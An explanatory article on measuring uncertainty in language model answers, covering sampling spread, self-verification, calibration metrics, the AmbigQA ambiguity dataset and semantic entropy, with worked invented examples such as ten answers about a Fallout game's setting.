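# Estimating uncertainty in language model outputs: sampling spread, self-report and pass rates

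## What is uncertain in a model's answer, and how an estimate is judged

Uncertainty estimation for language models means assigning a number to a model's output to show how far a reader should trust it. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The chatbots and coding assistants built on such models tend to answer in the same fluent tone whether they are right or wrong, so a usable estimate of doubt helps a system decide when to hold back an answer or pass the case to a person. The reason for the doubt is harder to identify. Ten attempts at one question may produce four different answers because the model lacks the fact, because all four answers are right, or because the question has more than one reading. Much of the research is about whether the outputs alone are enough to distinguish these cases.

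### From probabilities to samples

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each by their total turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $L$ tokens, given the request $x$, is then a product:

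$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written. Every request therefore comes with a distribution over all possible outputs, most of them wildly improbable.

To generate a text from this distribution, a system has to pick a token at each step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. The dart lands at a random point, and the token whose piece it hits comes next. The model then recomputes the probabilities with that token in place, and the process repeats until the text ends. The finished text is one sample. Drawing ten samples means running the whole process ten times from the same request. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it is deterministic.

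Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which need not produce the most probable whole text. Papers often call its output the model's most likely answer as a convenient approximation. Even the most probable text can be rare. In Aboulalaâ's example, the leading token has probability 0.45 at every step, so a run of seven leading tokens has probability $0.45^7 \approx 0.0037$, or about one draw in 270. This is a problem for any method that counts repeated answers, because a paragraph will seldom recur word for word among ten samples, though a place name easily can.

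Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the draws are. It divides every logit $z_v$ by a number $T$ before the conversion to probabilities:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

At $T=1$ the token probabilities are unchanged. As $T$ falls towards 0 the draws approach greedy decoding, and as it grows the tokens approach equal probability. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T=0.5$, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T=2$. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of tutoring systems, explains that temperature changes only how aggressively decoding explores the distribution, not the model's knowledge. The variation among samples therefore depends on the temperature as well as on the model and the request, and figures taken at different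 temperatures are not comparable. Many systems also truncate the distribution by deleting the least likely tokens before the draw, which reduces the variation further.

Users of some current commercial models can no longer adjust the temperature or truncation settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit these settings from their requests. On Claude Opus 5, any non-default value returns an error, according to Anthropic's *migration guide* for that model. Developers can still send the same question ten times, but they can't change the temperature to see how it affects the answers.

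### A knowledge gap, several valid answers, or an unclear request

Suppose someone asks what year a small-town railway station opened. The question has one right answer, but the model may not have learned it. If so, this is a knowledge gap, and the system should abstain or look up the year.

Suppose a model is asked to name an animal that lives in the desert. A camel and a fennec fox are both correct, so giving a different animal on each attempt doesn't show ignorance, and the model can answer freely. The example comes from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), in which Maiya Goloburda and colleagues separate sources of uncertainty by how a system should respond to each.

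Uncertainty can also come from an ambiguous question. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, though the date depends on the country. Any desert animal will satisfy a user who asks for one, but a user who wants the British release date gets a wrong answer if the model gives another country's. The model should therefore ask which country the user means. Such questions are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 count by Min and colleagues, who found this sort of ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.

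*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) sorts cases by considering an ideal respondent with all the knowledge now available in the world and the strongest possible reasoning. The uncertainty comes from the model if this respondent could settle on one correct answer, and from the question if the wording would still leave the answer open. This rule works for the railway station and the film. It works less well for the desert animal, because the ideal respondent would have no single correct answer to find and no reason to ask for clarification.

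Much of the literature uses two older terms, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model does not know, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data or the task itself and supposedly cannot be reduced. A knowledge gap is epistemic. Researchers often call both ambiguity and several valid answers aleatoric, but neither fits the term well. One follow-up question can remove an ambiguity, so it is reducible. Kirchhof and colleagues show that the label depends on how much of the conversation is considered. The uncertainty about the missing country is irreducible only if the conversation is taken to end at the user's first message. The variety in the desert animals example is hardly noise, since several answers are valid. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) seems right to call the traditional pair "too crude" for language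 models.

The pair does have an exact mathematical form, for a learner that keeps a whole range of candidate parameter settings $\theta$ in play:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The left side is the total uncertainty. The right side has the aleatoric part, which is the average entropy within each setting of the parameters, and the epistemic part, which measures how far the settings disagree with one another. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a deployed model is a single setting of the parameters, so the epistemic term is zero and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from missing facts. Comparing several models does not cleanly fix this. Kirchhof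 and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two parts had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which suggests that they largely measured the same thing.

### Three ways to put a number on doubt

Sampling spread measures how much several samples for one request differ. Some measures count how often the greedy answer recurs or how many distinct answers appear, and others first group answers that mean the same. Self-report is the model's assessment of its own answer. The model may state a confidence such as "80%", or it may be given its answer and asked whether it is true, in which case the estimate is the probability it assigns to the word "True". The pass rate, used mainly in programming, is the share of generated programs that pass a set of tests. Spread and self-report need only the model, or at most a second model to compare meanings, so a system can compute them without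 knowing the correct answer. A pass rate also requires someone to write tests, and it is only as good as those tests.

A simpler kind of estimate uses the probabilities of the output's tokens, without sampling more answers or asking the model how confident it is. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, found that the most basic version, one minus the probability of the whole output, is hard to outperform when answers are short. Many comparisons use it as a baseline, but it can't be computed for some commercial services because they return only text.

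### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Lin and colleagues note that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. For example, if a model is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer 60% confidence, the user can't use the scores to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

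Five invented answers show how far apart the two can be.

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | no | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | yes | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap in each group, weighted by the group's size:

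$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

With ten groups of equal width, all five answers under score A fall into the top group. Their mean confidence is 0.97 and their accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is 0.37, which is poor. Score B has an ECE of 0. Lin and colleagues warn that changing the groups can change how the methods under comparison rank.

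AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has three right answers and two wrong ones, which make six pairs. Score A orders five of the six correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Score B ties all six pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

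The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) asks what a user gains by throwing away the most doubtful answers first. Under score A the accuracy of the answers that remain, from all five down to one, runs 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, which averages 0.80. A perfect ordering would average 0.87, and random discarding 0.60. PRR places the score between these two:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}} \approx \frac{0.80 - 0.60}{0.87 - 0.60} \approx 0.75$$

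AUC stands for the area under the curve of remaining quality, which in this small case is the average. Score B gets a PRR of 0, and a score that does worse than random discarding gets a negative one. Vashurin and colleagues prefer PRR to AUROC because PRR accepts graded quality. AUROC needs a cutoff between right and wrong answers, and researchers have set that cutoff rather arbitrarily for free text. PRR figures are not always comparable across studies. Goloburda and colleagues, for instance, stop discarding at 75% of the answers, reasoning that no real system would reject everything.

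Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its accuracy at or above a chosen level. It is the measure closest to a deployment decision. With score A and a target of 75%, the system can answer four of the five questions, a coverage of 80%. With a target of 90%, coverage drops to 40%. With score B, the system can only answer every question or none, so it cannot reach either target.

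Score A is more useful than score B, even though its values are badly calibrated. Vashurin and colleagues correct scores like A by fitting an increasing curve from raw score to observed quality on a held-out set of answers, which calibrates the values without changing their order. This kind of rescaling cannot fix score B because it does not improve the ranking. Studies usually judge sampling spread by AUROC or PRR because an entropy of, say, 1.3 is not a probability and must be converted to one before its ECE has any meaning.

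### Predicting errors and predicting ambiguity

To use AUROC, a researcher must choose what the uncertainty score should detect. Most studies test whether it picks out wrong answers, but a few test whether it picks out ambiguous questions, and the AUROC value alone doesn't show which was tested. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) ran six uncertainty measures on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. All six scored 0.54 or 0.55 at predicting which questions in the AmbigQA dataset were ambiguous, barely above guessing. That result doesn't show whether the same measures catch mistakes.

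One of the dataset's questions asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust. The answer is granite for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor, and the scoring accepts either. If a model replies "granite" ten times out of ten, it is right, but the question is still ambiguous. Low uncertainty is therefore correct for predicting errors but wrong for detecting unclear questions. A different scoring rule can make the two tasks overlap. Goloburda and colleagues count any direct answer to an unclear question as an error and accept only a request for clarification, so in their mixed tests a score must flag ambiguity to predict errors well.

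### An invented example

Fallout is a series of video games set in different parts of a ruined America. Suppose a user asks a model, "Where does the new Fallout game take place?", and sampling the model ten times gives the following answers. The data are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| "Appalachia" (also the greedy answer) | 4 |
| "In Appalachia" | 2 |
| "Boston" | 3 |
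| "Las Vegas" | 1 |

The ten samples contain four distinct strings but only three places, each the setting of a real game in the series. The counts do not show why the answers differ. The model may lack the release dates it needs to pick the newest game reliably, which a lookup would resolve. Or the word "new" may be ambiguous, since it could mean the latest release or one the user has only just bought, and only the user can say which.

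## Counting repeated and distinct answers: a 2023 study of ambiguous questions

The simplest way to turn the ten Fallout answers into a number is to count them. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two such counts with two older confidence scores, on questions that often had more than one reading. The goal was selective answering, in which a system answers the questions it will probably get right and abstains from the rest. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the question was clear and only the answer was in doubt. The study used PaLM, a model Google introduced in 2022, so its numbers are dated. Later researchers have kept using its scores and revisited its negative result about ambiguity.

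### Four confidence scores

Likelihood, the simple baseline mentioned earlier, is the probability of the whole output in its exact wording. If the model divides its probability between "Appalachia" and "In Appalachia", the likelihood of each string is lower than the total probability of that answer.

Sampling repetition compares the samples with the greedy answer:

$$\text{repetition} = \frac{\text{number of samples that match the greedy answer}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

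Sampling diversity ignores the greedy answer and counts the distinct outputs:

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct outputs}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

Diversity is a confidence score, so it is higher when the samples contain fewer distinct strings. In the Fallout example, four of the ten samples match the greedy answer "Appalachia", so repetition is 0.4. The ten samples contain four distinct strings, so diversity is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

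The two counts can differ. Ten samples that split 7, 1, 1 and 1 also have a diversity of 0.6, but their repetition is 0.7 if the greedy answer is the common one. If the greedy answer appears four times, repetition is 0.4 regardless of the other six answers, but diversity is 0.8 if those six are all the same and 0.3 if they are all different.

Cole and colleagues drew ten samples for each question at temperature 0.5. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, so the repetition rate tends to overstate the probability of the model's top answer at temperature 1. The score can still rank questions if the lower temperature preserves their order, but the overstatement matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability.

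The fourth score, self-verification, comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper calls the score P(True) and obtains it with a second prompt that repeats the question and the model's answer and offers the options "True" and "False".

Kadavath and colleagues had reason to expect this to work, because their largest model was well calibrated when it judged answers that people had written. It was worse at judging its own answers, and without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the samples came from smaller models. This may be because the errors a model makes are the ones it rates as plausible.

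Two changes to the prompt helped. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC. The other change was to show the model five of its own samples, as "brainstormed ideas", before asking about one of them. This helped considerably with short answers and less with long ones, such as programs and worked solutions to maths problems. It also blurs the line between self-report and sampling spread, because the model can use the spread of its samples when it judges the answer.

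### What counts as the same answer

Both counts depend on a rule for when two answers match. Comparing strings takes little computation, but it counts answers with the same meaning as different. For example, the game Fallout 76 is set in Appalachia, "once known as West Virginia", according to its publisher's page (Bethesda, *What is Fallout 76?*, 2024). Simple clean-up can remove the word "In" from an answer, but it can't match "Appalachia" with "West Virginia".

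| Treatment of the Fallout samples | Distinct outputs | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Exact strings after deleting "In" | 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Exact strings, if two of the four "Appalachia" samples had read "West Virginia" | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the last row, six samples still name the same place, but the most common string, "Boston", appears only three times. The greedy answer is a different string, so repetition is 0.2 while agreement is 0.3. Papers don't always use these terms the same way. *Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (2024) uses "sampling repetition" for the share of the most common output, which is called agreement here.

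Exact matching works best when answers are short names or dates. When the wording is freer, it can make a measure useless. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, tried a rule that flags ambiguity by counting distinct answers. The rule labelled every question ambiguous because it treated paraphrases as separate answers. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning to avoid this problem.

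The number of samples affects the two counts differently. Repetition estimates a fixed quantity, the chance that a new sample matches the greedy answer. If that chance is 0.4, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.15, and one from forty samples about 0.08. Ten samples also allow only eleven possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, whereas likelihood is continuous. Many questions therefore get the same repetition score, which can lower the AUROC.

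Diversity changes with the sample count even when the model's uncertainty does not. Ten identical answers have a diversity of 0.9, while two identical answers have a diversity of 0.5. If a model produces only the four Fallout strings, its diversity is 0.6 after ten samples that include all four and 0.96 after a hundred. The number of distinct answers usually grows much more slowly than the number of samples, so the score rises towards 1 as more samples are drawn. Diversity scores are therefore comparable only when they are calculated from the same number of samples.

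### AmbigQA, the test set

To test these scores, Cole and colleagues needed unclear questions with their alternative readings recorded. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, had annotated 14,042 of the Google queries in Natural Questions. The dataset is formally named AmbigNQ, but researchers usually call it AmbigQA, after the task.

Crowd workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found several, they edited the question slightly for each answer so that only that answer fit. For the question about the first Harry Potter film, they separated the London premiere on 4 November 2001 from the cinema release on 16 November. A question counts as ambiguous if it has at least two of these pairs of edited question and answer.

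Min and colleagues sorted 100 examples by type, allowing more than one type per question.

| What is unclear | Share | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | The season in which Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*: 5 informally, 7 legally |
| Which property | 27% | The number of episodes in a season, with or without a bonus episode |
| Which person or thing | 23% | Career sacks by Clay Matthews: 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr., 91.5 for Clay Matthews III |
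| What type of answer | 16% | Who sings a song: the group or its lead singer |
| Which time | 13% | When "the new" season of *Family Guy* comes out |
| Which of several sub-questions | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during a certain movement |

The word "new" makes the Fallout question ambiguous in the same way as the *Family Guy* question. Many of the other ambiguities can't be detected from the wording alone. A reader who doesn't know that two football players are called Clay Matthews has no reason to suspect that the question is ambiguous. Min and colleagues therefore treat ambiguity as a property of the question together with the available evidence.

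This also makes the labels uncertain. Two workers who annotated the same questions independently had an F1 agreement of only 60.8, where 100 means that they found exactly the same answers. A review stage improved the labels, and on 50 reviewed questions the workers' answers matched those of Min and colleagues with an F1 of 89.0. Each development and test question went through two workers and a reviewer, and more than half of these questions were labelled ambiguous. Each training question had only one worker, and 47% were labelled ambiguous. Min and colleagues think the single workers missed some answers, so some of the dataset's "clear" questions probably have a second reading that nobody found.

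The opposite error is to treat compatible answers as distinct. For a question about where the oldest bristlecone pine is, the dataset lists a peak, a state and a country as separate answers. Lee and colleagues point out that these all describe one location at different levels of detail. They count 206 questions from the dataset that earlier methods flagged as ambiguous even though the answers are compatible.

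### Results on clear and ambiguous questions

Cole and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fit any of the recorded readings of an ambiguous question, so either Harry Potter date is correct. This lenient rule is fair to a model that can't know which reading the user had in mind, and it keeps the test focused on what the model knows. But if half the users mean the premiere and half mean the cinema release, either date satisfies only half of them. Figures under this rule aren't comparable with those in *Why Don't You Know?*, which used the stricter rule described earlier.

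On clear questions from Natural Questions, likelihood predicted correct answers best, with an AUROC of 0.843. Repetition reached 0.830, diversity 0.814 and self-verification 0.712. Likelihood also needs only one run of the model, while repetition needs eleven, counting the greedy answer. There would have been little reason to draw the extra samples if every question were sure to be clear.

The ranking changed on AmbigQA, where likelihood fell to 0.731 while repetition held at 0.821. Cole and colleagues found that repetition had an advantage across model sizes and kinds of uncertainty.

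Repetition kept its advantage over likelihood after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. With a tuned model, the system could answer 52.9% of the questions using repetition while keeping 80% of its answers right, compared with only 27.3% using likelihood. Tuning can distort a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found poor calibration in models trained on human feedback, and largely corrected it by raising the temperature to 2.5. But inflated probabilities alone can't explain the gap in coverage, because inflating them uniformly wouldn't change the order of the answers. The coverage result was probably the study's most useful one for systems built on tuned models, which are the kind most users now encounter.

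Self-verification has continued to do poorly in some later tests. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for self-verification, using three models on questions about tables. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement and 0.19 for self-verification on 50 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, but 50 questions are too few to settle which is better.

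Likelihood does not always do worse than sampling. *Selectively Answering Visual Questions* repeated the comparison on questions about photographs. Likelihood trailed the sampling scores by more than 10 points on most metrics when language models were given written captions, but it could match or beat them when multimodal models were given the images, and neither was clearly better overall in that setting.

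The stability of repetition on ambiguous questions may not generalize either. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used newer and smaller models and found that uncertainty measures predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. This is a reason not to assume that 0.821 would hold in other settings, though it doesn't directly contradict that result, because they didn't test repetition as such and used different models and a different judge of correctness.

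### Rewriting the question before answering

Cole and colleagues also proposed a method for answering ambiguous questions, called disambiguate-then-answer. The model first rewrites the question so that it has one meaning, then answers the rewritten version. For the Fallout question, it might write "Where does the most recently released Fallout game take place?" and then "Appalachia". This shows which reading the model chose and separates uncertainty about what the question means, which the study calls denotational uncertainty, from uncertainty about the answer.

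In symbols, if $q$ is the question, $i$ a possible reading and $a$ an answer, then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_i P(i \mid q)\,P(a \mid i, q)$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model takes "new" to mean the latest release with probability 0.7 and the game the user just bought with probability 0.3.

| Reading | Probability of the reading | Appalachia | Boston | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest release | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
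| Game the user just bought | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both together | | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The total for Appalachia is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Sampling can estimate this total without a list of the readings. A system runs the whole process ten times, letting the model choose a reading each time. It then discards the rewritten questions and counts the final answers.

A single likelihood can't replace this sum. After the model has written down the first reading, the likelihood of "Appalachia" is 0.8, which leaves out the doubt about the reading. The joint likelihood of the rewritten question and the answer is at most 0.56. In practice it is far lower, because the model could have worded the same reading in many ways, so it reflects the choice of words as much as any doubt. This gives sampling an advantage whenever a model writes something before its answer, and may be part of why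 likelihood did worse on unclear questions.

The method depends on the model considering more than one reading of the question. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that a model tends to settle on one interpretation when asked to rephrase an ambiguous question. If it chooses the same one in all ten runs, the samples agree, and the total above reduces to a single row of the table.

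### Predicting errors without detecting ambiguity

Repetition worked well on ambiguous questions, but Cole and colleagues found that the model's outputs were little help in identifying which questions were ambiguous. Using those outputs, they could classify 58% of the questions correctly. Labeling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time, since about 53% of them were. The AUROCs for repetition are therefore not evidence that it detects ambiguity.

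Five invented cases show how a score can succeed at one task and fail at the other. In each, the model produces ten samples, and its greedy answer is graded under the lenient rule.

| Question and model | Split of the ten samples | Repetition | Right? | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and the model knows the answer | 9, 1 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Clear, and the model is guessing | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | no | no |
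| Ambiguous, and the model considers one reading | 9, 1 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Ambiguous, and the model knows both answers | 6, 4 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Ambiguous, and the model is guessing | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | no | yes |

Every right answer has a higher repetition than every wrong one, so the AUROC for predicting correctness is 1. To detect ambiguity, we would treat low repetition as a sign that a question is ambiguous. Pairing each of the three ambiguous questions with each of the two clear ones gives six pairs. Low repetition orders two pairs correctly and two incorrectly, and the other two are ties, so the AUROC for ambiguity is 0.5, the same as guessing.

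The table also suggests why repetition can stay useful when questions are ambiguous. A model that can correctly answer two readings of a question divides its samples between two strings, while a model that is guessing may scatter them over many. AmbigQA questions have 2.1 distinct answers on average, so a model that can answer them will often still repeat its greedy answer about half the time. In *MAQA* (2024), entropy and consistency measures also estimated the model's uncertainty effectively on questions with several valid answers. Repetition would be less useful for questions with dozens of valid answers, because correct answers would then be as scattered as guesses.

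Two of the failures in the table have different causes, and taking more samples fixes neither. In the third row, the model misses or ignores a second reading and answers as if the question were clear. This should be common on AmbigQA, since the workers often found the alternative readings only by searching. In the second row, a gap in the model's knowledge makes its answers vary as they might if the question were ambiguous. Faulty labels probably also lower the measured accuracy, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong.

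Later work has confirmed the negative result with newer models. Chen and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy and a related measure of disagreement among samples could detect ambiguity in AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached. The AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56.

The formula for $P(a \mid q)$ shows why better counting won't solve this. The model in the earlier example assigned 0.62 to Appalachia, 0.29 to Boston and 0.09 to Las Vegas because it was unsure which game the user meant. Another model might be certain that the user means the latest release, but unsure which game that is, and assign the same three probabilities. At temperature 1, the two models' direct answers would have the same expected repetition and diversity, however many samples one drew.

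## Grouping answers by meaning: semantic entropy

String counts treat every change of wording as a change of answer. Semantic entropy corrects this by grouping the samples by meaning and then measuring how spread out the meanings are, though it still can't tell those two models apart.

Entropy is the sum of $-p \log p$ over all outcomes, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For ten samples, it ranges from 0 when all agree to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all differ. In the Fallout example, the four strings have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 1.28 nats. Merging "Appalachia" with "In Appalachia" leaves three places with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.90.

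The difference between the two figures is the variation in wording:

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_c P(c)\,H(\text{strings} \mid c)$$

$c$ runs over the meanings, and the last term is the average spread of wordings within one meaning. Only the Appalachia group has two wordings, split 4 to 2, so the term is 0.6 × 0.64 ≈ 0.38. It can't be negative, so the entropy of the strings is never lower than that of the meanings. With full sentences, the wording term can be much larger than the entropy of the meanings. For example, ten different paraphrases of one answer have a string entropy of 2.30, the same as ten answers with different meanings.

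### From samples to a score

A system first samples several answers to a question, usually ten. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used entailment to decide which answers mean the same thing. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other. They attached the question to both answers before testing for entailment, because an answer like "Appalachia" isn't a full statement on its own.

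A much smaller model trained to recognise entailment makes these judgments. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand and found that the model was 92.7% accurate on one dataset and 95.5% on another. The system compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. The answer joins the group it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none.

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the samples that express it, and semantic entropy (SE) is the entropy of those sums:

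$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

The samples cover only some of the possible meanings, so the group totals have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If a service returns only text, a discrete version replaces each probability with the group's share of the samples. This is the version in the Fallout figures:

| Meaning | Samples | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
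|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachia | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Boston | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Las Vegas | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The grouping step can separate answers that belong together or merge answers that don't. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when a television service launched, which some samples answered with "1998" and others with "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. "West Virginia" and "Appalachia" could fail in the same way, since the region is larger than the state. A blog post of the same title by OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which the system treated "brain" and "central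 nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 reading comprehension questions from CoQA. They counted an answer as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer.

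With the largest model, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups instead gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. These figures probably understate the method's performance, because OATML later reported bugs that had lowered the 2023 results. OATML also changed the estimator to weight each group's log probability by the group's probability instead of weighting all groups equally.

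Grouping by meaning may add little when answers are very short. Cole and colleagues briefly tried replacing exact string matching with a trained answer-matching model in their repetition score and saw no meaningful improvement.

The 2024 *Nature* paper moved to sentence-length answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and school mathematics. They withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 1 and once at a low temperature. GPT-4 compared the low-temperature answer with the reference answer.

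| Score | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Self-verification, with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The discrete version performed about as well as the full one, so the method also works with services that hide their probabilities.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may simply mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write 21 biographies and split them into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim, averaged over the six questions. This score had a higher AUROC than both self-checking methods in the comparison,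 although one of them was slightly more accurate after the system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

Farquhar and colleagues intend the method to catch only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly name KRAS G12D on the next. The method is not meant to catch misconceptions learned from the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or deliberate lies.

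They nonetheless infer that confabulations are a principal kind of error, because a classifier that could in principle detect every kind scored lower than semantic entropy. This inference is weak, because the classifier learned from only 400 examples per dataset and may just have been a poor one.

### Meanings that ten samples miss

A meaning with a probability of 0.05 has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten samples. The formula then assigns it zero probability, so the estimated entropy tends to be too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction from ecology, where researchers face the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from limited sightings.

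The correction starts from the meanings that appear exactly once. If there are many of these, there are probably others that the samples missed. With $n$ samples, $k$ observed meanings and $f_1$ meanings seen once, the estimated coverage and the estimated total number of meanings are

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad \widehat{|S|} = \frac{k}{\hat C}$$

In the Fallout example only Las Vegas appears once. The coverage is 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 3.3 instead of 3. The corrected entropy shrinks each observed share by the coverage and gives extra weight to meanings that ten draws could easily have missed:

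$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \log(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

This raises the estimate from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. The coverage formula fails when every sample has a different meaning, because it then gives zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore make a second estimate of the number of meanings from graded similarities between the answers, and use the larger of the two whenever both exist.

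The corrected estimate from ten samples was tested against the ordinary semantic entropy of a hundred samples, which stood in for the unknown true value. Across five small open models and four datasets, the corrected estimate always had the lowest mean squared error. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, it cut the error from 1.68 to 0.80. It also detected wrong answers better than the other entropy estimates did, though the estimated number of meanings, used alone as a score, detected them better still.

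OATML's advice that about five samples are plenty doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Underestimating every entropy does little harm if the questions still rank in roughly the same order by entropy. The underestimate matters more when a system compares the entropy with a fixed threshold.

### Answers that are partly alike

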